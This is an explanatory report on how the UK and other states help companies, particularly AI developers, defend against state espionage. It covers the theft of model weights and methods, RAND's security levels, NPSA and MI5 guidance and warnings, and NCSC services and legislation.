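# How states outside the United States protect strategically important companies from espionage, and what suits AI developers

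## What do states offer companies against espionage, and what does an AI developer need protecting?

Governments steal commercial secrets from foreign companies, and other governments try to stop them. Part of this work is counter-intelligence, which means finding spies and arresting or expelling them. Another part is protective security, which means making a target harder to spy on, steal from or sabotage, whoever the attacker is. Several states run agencies that help private companies with protective security. In the UK, an arm of MI5, the domestic security service, and a part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, do this. Israel, Canada, Australia, Japan, France, South Korea and Germany have their own arrangements.

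State protection usually goes first to critical national infrastructure, the systems (electricity, water, telecoms) whose loss would seriously harm a country. Technology companies came into view later. In 2023 the security chiefs of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand appeared together in public for the first time, to warn young firms in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology that foreign states were after their work. MI5's investigations into Chinese activity had risen sevenfold between 2018 and 2022, according to The Independent's *MI5 warns of sharp rise in foreign states trying to steal secrets*. (That number tracks how hard MI5 was looking as well as how much there was to find.)

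### Why a company cannot do this alone

Even the very good security that a rich technology firm can buy may not be enough. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

Part of the trouble is that companies lack information about the most advanced state attacks. National security officials told RAND that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that plans from published incidents therefore prepares only for the kinds of attack that were exposed. An attacking state also has an economic advantage, since it can build an intrusion tool once and use it on many victims, so attacking one more company costs it little.

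States also have powers that companies lack. A company cannot tap a suspect's phone, search the offices of a front company, arrest anybody or threaten a foreign government with consequences. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft as the most important item on the agenda. According to the paper, only serving officials can realistically lead that work. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that several recommendations would be good for its business, though deterrence is not one of the services it sells.

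The third gap is vetting, a state check on a person's background before they get access to sensitive work. An employer can ring referees and look for a criminal record, but it cannot look up an applicant in intelligence files. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI laboratories, data centres and government, has designed a five-tier vetting scheme for private firms. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents the scheme as the closest a private employer can get to a government clearance, but leaves open whether that is close enough.

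### The ways in

Network intrusion is a familiar form of espionage against companies. In Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in 2010, attackers used targeted phishing messages to get at the trade secrets of Google and other leading American companies.

Spies also get information by recruiting people. A front company for Chinese intelligence paid a British aviation expert for technical information on military aircraft, The Independent reported. The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google and an insider, meaning someone who misuses legitimate access, by choice or under pressure. Prosecutors alleged that he copied files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, and that within weeks of starting he was offered a job as chief technology officer in Beijing, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American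 Silicon*. Google detected unauthorised uploads only in December 2023. A San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that he took over 2,000 documents. The allegations seem to describe an engineer building a career in China more than an agent run by an intelligence officer. If so, a security service looking for foreign handlers might have found none.

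Companies can lose technology through investment and joint ventures without any theft in the ordinary sense. Smith's Harlow, a British engineering firm, made a deal with a Chinese company and handed over vital technology. The Chinese company then pulled out, and Smith's Harlow went into administration in 2020.

Academic partnerships can also expose research to espionage. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has warned of "espionage, theft, and duplicitous collaboration" aimed at British AI research, according to TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research*. TechRadar names no project that lost work this way, so the warning is an assessment rather than a documented case.

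Physical attacks range from planting a device to an armed break-in. RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of the machine it plugs into. Badge logs can be falsified, as in the Ding case, where a colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was in China so that he seemed to be at work.

Competitors can also copy an AI model's capabilities without a break-in, by training their own model on the outputs of the more capable one. This is called knowledge distillation. Three US agencies (CISA, the NSA and the FBI) accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of doing this to American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The companies allegedly spread the requests across pools of paid accounts and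 resellers to hide their source. The agencies said only that the Chinese government likely knew, so how far this counts as state espionage is arguable.

Defending one of these routes well does not protect the others. RAND counted 38 distinct ways to steal an AI model's weights, in nine categories, and argues that money spent fixing software flaws will not make up for an employee who can be bribed.

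### Six kinds of help

Agencies offer companies six kinds of help against espionage. This section illustrates them with Tarn, an imaginary AI developer with three hundred staff, one valuable model, a rented data centre and a funding round about to close.

*Advice* is guidance on how to make a company harder to steal from. For example, Tarn downloads a guide to screening investors, and an adviser visits to check the data centre's doors. The guidance carries more weight if the adviser comes from a technical authority, a public body whose advice on one kind of security is the government's official standard, but Tarn can still ignore it.

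In a *warning*, the agency tells the company something it knows about a threat. For example, an official rings Tarn's head of security to tell her that one of the new investors is a front, or that a hacking group has just registered web addresses that imitate Tarn's login page. Usually the official will not explain how the agency knows, so the board has to decide how far to trust the warning.

*Assurance* is an independent check that a product, supplier or company meets a stated security standard. Tarn buys its locks from an approved list and pays an accredited tester to attack its network.

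*Monitoring* means the agency, or a tool it supplies, watches Tarn's systems for signs of attack. For example, a filter might use a secret list of hostile web addresses to check every address that Tarn's machines look up. Tarn gets an alarm it could not have built itself, and the state learns something about Tarn's traffic.

*Intervention* goes further, because agency staff or tools act on Tarn's own systems. After a break-in, they might isolate servers and delete the intruder's software. Tarn may have invited them, but some laws let an agency come in uninvited. A company with secrets will care a great deal whether the law where it operates allows this.

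*Direction* is a legally binding order to take or stop a security measure. For example, a ministry orders Tarn to remove a supplier's equipment within ninety days, even if that disrupts its schedule.

A state can publish guidance without a special statute, but it needs one to intervene in a company or direct it by compulsion. Such laws often apply only after a designation, a formal decision that a company, system or technology falls under a special protective regime. The list runs roughly from measures a company can refuse to those it cannot, but the later measures are not necessarily more helpful. One telephone call about the investor could help Tarn more than a team of responders six months later.

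### What an AI developer has to protect

The first asset to protect is the model weights, the trained numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. RAND cited 2024 estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with existing weights cost less than half a cent. This gap makes weights unusual. Someone who steals a jet engine design still has to build the engine, but someone who steals weights can run the model with computers and knowledge of its architecture, which may be partly inferable from the weights themselves. The thief can then use the model without any of the developer's restrictions, and no one can recall the copy. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked permanently.

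A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and RAND considers that size an advantage for the defender. Over an ordinary link of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. If hardware capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the same copy would take around 185 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

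A cap of that kind does not protect training methods, the know-how that makes a model better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that an important method can be passed on in a casual conversation, and that it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. These methods are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief without them can still sell the method.

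An AI developer needs to protect the designs of its chips and clusters, the thousands of processors that train a model together, as well as the hardware itself. Ding's files reportedly included specifications for Google's own AI chips and for the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Clusters are also a target for sabotage, and Thiergart and colleagues want defenders to protect the integrity and availability of a developer's systems as well as their secrecy.

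An AI developer's staff also need protecting, because they know its methods and have access to the model weights. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job interview among the ways attackers can use people to gain access. Its strictest benchmark includes active personal protection for executives and for employees who handle sensitive material.

### RAND's five security levels

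RAND's 2024 report also supplied the scale that most later work on the subject uses. It grades a system by the attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
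| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, of a kind the top states can run over 100 times a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

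RAND describes its top security level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. Systems at the lower four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND based the levels on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. On the top two, some thought that SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is best read as a calibrated collective judgement that nobody has measured against real attacks.

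RAND judged that SL5 was not possible in 2024 and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Developers set themselves lower targets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, meant its ASL-3 security standard to protect against most attackers, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and its own employees, but the only state programmes it covered were those using broad, non-targeted techniques. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that policy as it then stood, along with Anthropic's expectation that it would later need a higher standard against states.

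Later work has kept the five levels and built on them. The SL5 Task Force's draft of March 2026 turns the top level into specific controls, and describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for protecting training methods. Its two highest levels involve government-standard vetting, shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel, and they think some of this may be impossible without government involvement. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

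All of this work is American and mostly concerns the American government. A developer in London or Tel Aviv needs the same things from a state with different laws and a different budget. It also has to consider that this state might itself be an intruder. RAND's analysis assumes a foreign thief working in secret, and it cautions that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets.

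So the comparison asks four things of each country:

- What is on offer, in terms of the six kinds of help? An agency that publishes excellent advice may have no way of sharing a secret warning.
- What is compulsory? A company that asks for help may find that it has also taken on duties, or let officials into its systems.
- Who pays? Gekker and colleagues argue that some defences against states cost more than any one company can justify commercially, which leaves the question of who covers the rest.
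- Are AI developers eligible at all? Many schemes began with power grids and defence contractors in mind, and a company that trains models may be neither.

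## What does the UK's National Protective Security Authority do for a private company?

A British company worried about spies can turn to two public bodies. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, advises on computers and networks. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, is the UK's technical authority for physical and personnel security, and advises on matters such as controlling access to the server room and screening new staff.

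NPSA opened in March 2023, replacing the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI). Since 2007, CPNI had worked mainly on terrorist threats to critical national infrastructure, so an AI start-up was not an obvious candidate for its help. NPSA has a wider remit, and ProtectUK, a police website for counter-terrorism advice, listed tech start-ups, event venues and universities among the organisations NPSA would help.

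At its launch, NPSA (2023) said it wanted to reach ten times as many customers by 2025. It could hardly do that by sending officers to each firm. NPSA says it delivers advice primarily through campaigns and online self-service, with some in-person work, so most companies that use it will probably never meet its staff.

### What a company can get

Anyone can read most of NPSA's guidance. An April 2026 index from NPSA lists guidance on data centres, shared offices and laboratories, home working, the use of AI in protective security, and cameras and door controls that connect to a network. NPSA and NCSC wrote the guidance on cameras and door controls together, because a networked camera is a computer, and an attacker who gets into the security system may be able to open a door or switch off an alarm. For a developer that rents its computing, the data centre guidance is probably the most useful.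 It advises operators and their customers each to have their own plan for managing risk, so Tarn, the imaginary developer, should not assume that its data centre operator's plan protects its model weights.

NPSA's material for young technology companies goes by the name Secure Innovation. CPNI and NCSC launched it in May 2021, after consulting firms that worked on emerging technology, as NCSC announced at the time. In 2024 the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, joined the UK in a shared campaign under the same name. A start-up with offices in London and Toronto can therefore work from broadly consistent advice. The countries adapt it to their own laws. The American edition, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Secure Innovation*, deals with US export controls, for instance. (The American centre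 shares its initials with Britain's NCSC, but it is a counter-intelligence body.)

Under this method, the company first identifies the assets whose loss would harm it most, then works out how someone might get at them. The American edition lists seven routes: insiders, computer networks, physical access, foreign travel, investment, foreign laws and suppliers. The company then puts barriers, such as a locked room or a firewall, around the assets it identified. It limits access to employees who need it and watches for unusual access.

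Under the guidance, a company entering a partnership should ask why it is collaborating, with whom, and what it will share. It should check whether the partner has links to a foreign army or security service, trace the money, and find out whether the partner's home government could compel it to hand over data. The American edition gives the example of China's National Intelligence Law, which does not let an organisation refuse a request from the intelligence agencies.

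The agencies advertise these precautions as sensible and cheap, and they are. But a company that followed all of them would still sit fairly low on RAND's scale, because they include nothing like the hardware limits on outgoing data or the isolated networks that RAND wants for the top levels.

NPSA's *Secure Innovation for investors* is separate advice for the people who fund these companies. It may be the more effective of the two in practice, because an investor can make security a condition of funding. The American version suggests that investors do this. NPSA runs another campaign, Secure Business, for companies that do business abroad more generally.

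#### Staff and recruiters

Secure Innovation lists checks for new employees: identity, nationality and immigration status, work and education history, criminal and financial records, references, and public information about them online. The American list also includes national security vetting, but only for people who need classified government information, so the guidance does not narrow the vetting gap.

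After hiring, the guidance advises companies to watch for changes in working patterns, conflicts with colleagues, unexplained wealth and careless handling of sensitive data. The American edition suggests helping employees who are in difficulty, on the theory that people who feel better treated are less likely to do harm. That approach suits insiders who are resentful or in debt, but it would have done less to stop Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets, who seems to have been pursuing a better job. The useful warning sign in his case was his uploads to a personal account, which the guidance covers under monitoring of IT systems.

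Some recruitment starts outside the company. In October 2023, MI5's director-general, Ken McCallum, said suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, some through LinkedIn, according to City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*. NPSA's main response is the Think Before You Link campaign, which teaches people to recognise such approaches. A company can share it with staff without asking anyone.

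#### Equipment, action plans and reviews

NPSA also has a Catalogue of Security Equipment, which lists products that meet its standards. This is assurance in the sense defined earlier, so a buyer doesn't have to rely on the seller's claims. It covers only the product, so the company is still responsible for checking that, for example, a good lock isn't fitted to a weak door frame.

The Personalised Action Plan is a free online tool that NPSA describes as a way to offer tailored advice "at scale". A company answers 25 questions, which takes five to ten minutes, and the tool produces a list of things to do. According to Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan*, it is intended for technology organisations with up to 50 employees, though a business of any size may use it. Tarn, with three hundred staff, could use it but would probably learn little from a tool meant for much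 smaller firms.

In July 2026, NPSA's *Secure Innovation* page advertised funding for part of the cost of security reviews for up to 500 early-stage technology organisations. An approved reviewer assesses the company's current security and gives advice, using a framework that NPSA and NCSC wrote, according to Cyber Exchange's *The Government launches the Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme*. The reviewer can notice things that a questionnaire cannot, such as a visitors' entrance that opens onto the engineers' desks. But the review covers the company's own security practices, so it is unlikely to reveal who is targeting the company.

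| Help | Who can have it | Does a person come? |
|---|---|---|
| Published guidance, including Secure Innovation | Anyone, though much of it addresses founders and investors | No |
| Catalogue of Security Equipment | Companies choosing security products | No |
| Personalised Action Plan | Any business, with firms of up to 50 employees in mind | No |
| Security review | Up to 500 early-stage technology organisations, as of July 2026 | An approved reviewer assesses the company |
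| In-person engagement | NPSA's 2023 description sets no criteria | Yes, someone from NPSA |

The last row matters most to a large AI developer, but it is the vaguest. NPSA mentions in-person engagement with industry but gives no size or sector that would entitle a company to a named adviser. CPNI's history suggests that infrastructure operators have the longest-standing relationships. A frontier developer is too big for the start-up schemes, so it would have to ask for an adviser, and NPSA would have to agree that it mattered enough.

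### How MI5's intelligence reaches a company

NPSA's guidance draws on MI5's knowledge of threats, but its public booklets generally leave out names and dates. A company would most like to know whether a particular investor or research partner is a front, and MI5 has tended to give that sort of warning in private. For universities, this meant "a quiet word with senior leaders and research managers", according to *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), an article on Wonkhe, a site about British higher education.

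On 30 September 2026 MI5 published an "Espionage Alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), which funds academic research. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the first alert MI5 had independently published, though it had sent others before. The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* describes one sent to Parliament in November 2025 about Chinese attempts to recruit people in Westminster.

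The alert alleges that CGTRI's main purpose is to fund research that improves the technical espionage capabilities of China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS). More than 100 academics with UK links had worked on CGTRI projects in AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary files). MI5 accepted that many of them had acted in good faith, because the institute had obscured its links to the MSS. Some may not have known that CGTRI was funding the work.

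MI5 addressed its advice to universities and researchers, not companies. According to London Loves Business' *British spies warns academics after Chinese intelligence plot uncovered*, MI5 "strongly advised" institutions to review any work with CGTRI immediately and told academics to find out who ultimately funds any collaboration with a Chinese institution. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, went further and wrote to every vice-chancellor to ensure that they helped their staff end all arrangements with CGTRI.

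Neither the alert nor the letter is an order, but the alert changes the legal position of anyone who carries on. Section 3 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service in its UK-related activities, if the person knows this or ought reasonably to know it. Section 17 covers taking a material benefit from such a service, so a research grant might itself be a problem. Before 30 September, an academic with CGTRI money could plausibly say that nobody could have known. The alert states that MI5 has now made the link public, and Wonkhe concludes that anyone doing CGTRI-funded research ought to know about it.

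That conclusion is probably right for a professor whose vice-chancellor has forwarded the minister's letter. It is less certain for somebody who missed the news. Under section 3, as quoted in a Guardian report relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the offence depends on what a person ought to have realised given what else they knew. A court would have to decide whether a published alert is enough. According to the same report, MI5 consulted the Crown Prosecution Service, which decides on prosecutions in England and Wales, about the alert's legal section. That suggests MI5 wanted people to take the legal risk seriously.

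A spokesperson for China's London embassy called the accusations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and said that the embassy had made a formal protest and that academic exchanges were voluntary and lawful, according to The Free Press Journal's *UK Universities To Cut Ties With China Research Institute*. Some of the coverage also uses the phrase "malicious slander", which comes from the embassy's reply to a different warning in June 2026, when the Five Eyes agencies accused Chinese spies of recruiting through online job sites. In the quoted remarks, the embassy rejects the whole allegation without explaining who funds CGTRI, and MI5 gives its conclusions without the intelligence behind them. An outsider has to judge by the credibility of the two governments, much as Tarn's board would after a telephone call about an investor.

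The alert matters to companies too, because the section 3 offence applies to persons generally, and AI developers hire academics, sponsor their laboratories and publish with them. A developer that co-funds a university project that also receives CGTRI money could end up helping the MSS and breaking the law. Finding that money may be hard. Wonkhe points out that the UK has no national database of international research collaborations, and that tracing the ultimate source of an overseas partner's funds is very difficult. MI5 has named one institute, which helps anyone who was dealing with it much more than anyone dealing with another such institute.

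### What advice could have done for Smith's Harlow

In a joint address in July 2022, the heads of MI5 and the FBI used the collapse of Smith's Harlow as a lesson for business. The engineering firm's Chinese partner, Futures Aerospace, had pulled out after receiving its technology. The two firms had agreed on three technology transfers under a 2017 deal, according to Relocate Magazine's *Businesses warned of Chinese state interference*.

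Advice like Secure Innovation's would have been relevant. The guidance has a company ask what it would lose if an investor backed out, how it would recover its intellectual property if a partner broke an agreement, and whether it could enforce a contract in a foreign court. A board that had worked through those questions might have handed over the least valuable technology first, or held back whatever the firm could not survive losing. But the deal came four years before Secure Innovation and six years before NPSA, when CPNI was mainly concerned with terrorism and infrastructure.

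It is less clear that advice would have saved the firm. A background check looks for bad signs in a partner's past, and a genuine company with real funds may not have any. Futures Aerospace could also have signed in good faith and changed its mind later. The Independent lists the case among examples of interference by the Chinese government, but the published story describes a commercial partner that walked away and does not show who, if anyone, was directing it. A private warning from MI5 would have been more useful than any checklist, but MI5 could have given one only if it knew something about the buyer.

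A firm that needs a buyer's money may also go ahead with a deal despite knowing the risks, because guidance does not provide another buyer. Only a power to stop the deal would make a difference then, and NPSA has none. Ministers can now block or unwind some transactions under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which came too late for Smith's Harlow.

An AI developer negotiating a partnership faces a worse version of the same difficulty, because a partner who leaves with the model weights has little left to build.

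### Advice without orders

Under the Security Service Act 1989, MI5's functions include protecting national security and safeguarding the country's economic well-being against threats from abroad, which is the legal basis for advising companies. The Act does not empower MI5 to order a company to improve its security. MI5 has covert investigative powers, used under warrant, but those are for catching spies. NPSA describes its work as research, guidance, training, campaigns and engagement, and claims no right to inspect companies or compel them to act.

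Of the six kinds of help, NPSA provides advice and some assurance, and MI5 provides warnings. As part of this service, neither body monitors a company's systems, intervenes in them, or directs anyone.

The company also remains responsible for its own security. *Secure Innovation & Trusted Research Guidance*, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took from NPSA and NCSC material, carries a disclaimer that the two authorities do not guarantee its accuracy or completeness. It tells readers to use their own judgement and get independent professional advice. Such disclaimers are routine, but this one means that a developer that follows the official guidance and still loses its model weights should not expect the state to share the blame.

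This arrangement suits AI developers because they can ask NPSA for help without taking on new duties or letting officials into their systems. The drawback is that a company that has received a specific warning about a partner can no longer claim ignorance under the National Security Act. That is a reason to take legal advice soon after the call, but hardly a reason to avoid calling.

The obvious weakness of advice is that companies can ignore it or never come across it. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, published a report on China in July 2023, four months after NPSA opened. It judged the resources the government had devoted to the Chinese threat completely inadequate. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, replied that the committee had taken most of its evidence in 2020 and that policy had moved on since. He had a point, since NPSA itself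 was new. Three years later, though, MI5 still found it necessary to warn universities about AI work that more than 100 academics had done with money from CGTRI, even though universities had been among NPSA's intended customers from the start. Wonkhe took the decision to publish the warning as a sign that the usual quiet methods had not been effective enough this time, and that seems the best explanation.

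## How far does the UK's National Cyber Security Centre go in defending a private company?

NCSC comes closer to a company's own systems than NPSA does. It opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, so its staff can draw on what GCHQ learns by spying on attackers. This connection is also companies' main reason to be wary of NCSC, because GCHQ exploits the kinds of security holes that NCSC tells them how to close.

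NCSC's legal basis is section 3 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994. It allows GCHQ to spy by monitoring and interfering with signals and equipment, and also to give advice and assistance on protecting information. Parliament widened the advice function in 2016, so GCHQ may now help any organisation or person where it considers this appropriate. An AI developer is eligible, whatever its sector, but can't insist on help. NCSC can't use this function to make a company accept help or follow advice. The word "assistance" leaves room for NCSC staff to work on a company's servers if the company invites them.

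In the April *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) said that the government would set standards, share intelligence and provide guidance, but that no government could make a company's decisions for it. The NCSC's services mostly fit that description, although some go much deeper than others.

### Guidance and Early Warning

Anyone can read NCSC's guidance. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) describes a set from 1 October 2026 on preparing for a highly disruptive attack, reducing the risk of one and recovering afterwards. Disruption has been the main British worry since the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025. But a spy copying an AI developer's model weights wants the company to carry on as normal, so a plan for restoring systems after a shutdown would not help Tarn notice the spy.

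NCSC starts to deal with Tarn individually through Early Warning, a free service. Tarn registers the internet addresses and domain names it uses. NCSC gathers records of suspicious activity from its own sources, security companies and others, including some feeds that Tarn could not buy. One common kind of record comes from a server that criminals used to control infected computers and that researchers have since taken over. Every infected computer that still connects to it reveals its address. Early Warning compares the records with Tarn's list and alerts Tarn to any match.

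The alert might mean that one of Tarn's machines is running malware or scanning other people's networks. It might only mean that a server has an open port or out-of-date software visible to anyone on the internet.

Enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service rose by 52% in a year, and the service matched and sent out more than 50 million events in twelve months, according to the *NCSC Annual Review* by techUK, the technology industry's trade body, which came out on 3 November 2026. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 8,500 organisations received notice of a suspected compromise. Because there were so many more events than organisations notified, most of the events were probably minor or repeated, but somebody at Tarn would still have to read them.

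Early Warning counts as monitoring in this report, but it works from outside Tarn's network. NCSC installs nothing there and sees only traces that others have already recorded. That works well against attackers who reuse the same servers against thousands of victims. A state that sets up new servers for a single target may leave nothing to match, unless GCHQ happens to be watching that state's hackers. Tarn should sign up anyway, since it costs almost nothing and reveals little more than a list of network addresses.

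### Certificates and assessments

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic security. A company has to show that it has firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over who has which account, and malware protection. At the ordinary level, an independent body checks the company's answers to a questionnaire. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's machines. The certificate lasts a year. The number of certificates grew by almost 20% in the latest year, according to techUK.

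ITPro reports from the annual review that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or remote services. Cyber Essentials offers some protection against all four. However, the figure covers only detected incidents, which probably leaves out many of the best state attacks. A certified company would be somewhere around SL1 on RAND's scale, with parts of SL2.

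The Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) is much more demanding. NCSC wrote it for organisations that run essential services, and regulators use it to assess them. It has 14 principles under four aims, which are managing risk, protecting against attack, detecting attacks and limiting the damage. Assessors judge outcomes rather than products. For example, they check whether a company's staff would recognise an intruder from what its monitoring software records, not just whether it owns the software. Tarn doesn't have to use the CAF but could choose to, and it is the more useful of the two for a developer worried about states. However, it has no specific guidance on model weights.

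NCSC also plans to launch a basic first version of the Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme before the end of 2026. The scheme will provide assurance about firms that carry out simulated attacks. That would help Tarn choose a testing firm, which is otherwise hard because a clean report could result from either a strong network or a weak testing team.

### Staff exchange and intelligence sharing

Through the Industry 100 scheme, companies lend staff to NCSC part-time while continuing to pay them. The secondees need security clearance, so Tarn would gain an employee whom the state has vetted and who knows which NCSC analyst to call. This would help with the vetting gap, but only for one or two people and only for the government's purposes, so Tarn could not use it to have its whole research team checked.

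NCSC also runs the Cyber League, a group of industry experts who work with its analysts on current threats. These schemes matter because a lot of useful intelligence is too sensitive to publish but can be shared with people NCSC knows and trusts. Jarvis described classified intelligence as the thing government has that industry can't replicate. But neither scheme entitles a member to a warning. If GCHQ learns that a foreign service is inside Tarn's network, it has to weigh telling Tarn against the risk of revealing how it knows.

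### Who gets help after an attack

Between 1 September 2025 and 31 August 2026, NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, according to ITPro. Of these, 337 needed its support, and 80 of the 337 (about 4% of all reports) were nationally significant. Roughly four in five reports therefore led to no direct support from NCSC.

The figures show that the NCSC sorts cases by severity, so a company should plan for the possibility that its case won't rank among the most severe. The 18% figure isn't a company's chance of getting help, because some reports concern attacks that failed or that a company's own staff can handle.

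The number of nationally significant incidents also seems to have fallen sharply, since Jarvis said in April that NCSC had handled over 200 the year before. Neither ITPro nor techUK explains the drop, which could reflect fewer serious attacks or a change in how NCSC counts them. Any lull may already have ended, as Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. If reports increase and the number of analysts doesn't, NCSC would have to be more selective about which ones it pursues.

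In 2018 the NCSC and the police published a scale that shows roughly how incidents are sorted. Its six categories run from a national emergency down to an attack on an individual, and they depend on the effect on government, essential services, the economy, or organisations of different sizes. Ransomware that stopped a hospital group would rank high. The theft of Tarn's weights fits the scale badly, because nothing stops working, the only immediate victim is a company with three hundred staff, and the harm comes later, when a foreign state runs the model.

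Before any incident, a developer could explain to the NCSC what its model can do and why a state would want it, so that whoever takes an emergency call does not have to work this out then.

If NCSC does take the case, its analysts can compare the traces with what GCHQ knows about particular groups, say what those groups usually do next, and bring in the National Crime Agency. The company normally pays a commercial incident response firm to find and remove the intruder. NCSC publishes a list of firms that meet its standard, and Tarn should sign a contract with one before it needs help.

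### Cyber Shield, and where intervention would begin

Cyber Shield is a five-year programme to build automated cyber defence on a national scale. According to techUK, NCSC will provide the core platform and the data, and industry will build the defensive tools. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the programme as building "agentic detection, analysis and response", meaning that AI agents would do much of the work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that the system would find and fix weaknesses across government and critical infrastructure networks, and that its first phase has £60 million in funding.

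The help NCSC routinely offers a company like Tarn goes no further than monitoring from outside. NCSC would be intervening if a tool running on its platform could itself change something on Tarn's network, for instance by blocking a connection, disabling an account or installing a patch. Under its advice function, NCSC could do this only with Tarn's agreement.

Agreeing would be a serious decision for an AI developer. An agent with permission to change settings can interrupt a training run by mistake. It is also one more account with deep access, and an attacker who took control of the platform might reach every network connected to it. But a defender that acts in seconds could stop someone partway through copying the weights, which an alert the next morning can't do.

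Tarn will not face this question for some time, because the networks Martin describes do not include private companies outside critical infrastructure. In November 2026 techUK was still asking the government how its members could take part. An AI developer may well first take part in Cyber Shield as a supplier, since Jarvis has asked the frontier AI companies to develop tools for national defence with the government.

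### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The NCSC's own services are voluntary, but the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 impose security duties on operators of essential services and some digital businesses. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend those regulations.

The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025. The Commons gave it a third reading on 16 June 2026, and the Lords examined it in committee on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Miller describes in *Cyber security* how the Lords later added a clause on AI agents and MPs debated the Bill again. At the end of November 2026 it had not become law. Ministers were planning another amendment to require a review of whether the rules should cover government services, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack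 Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Martin reports that nobody expects enforcement before 2028.

The Bill's new groups are the ones that matter to an AI developer.

| Whom the Bill brings in | When an AI developer would count |
|---|---|
| Data centres above a size threshold | If it runs a large data centre of its own |
| Large and medium managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT or security | If it sells that kind of continuing service |
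| Large load controllers, which manage electricity flows to or from smart appliances | Almost never |
| Critical suppliers that a regulator designates | If an essential service came to depend on its model |

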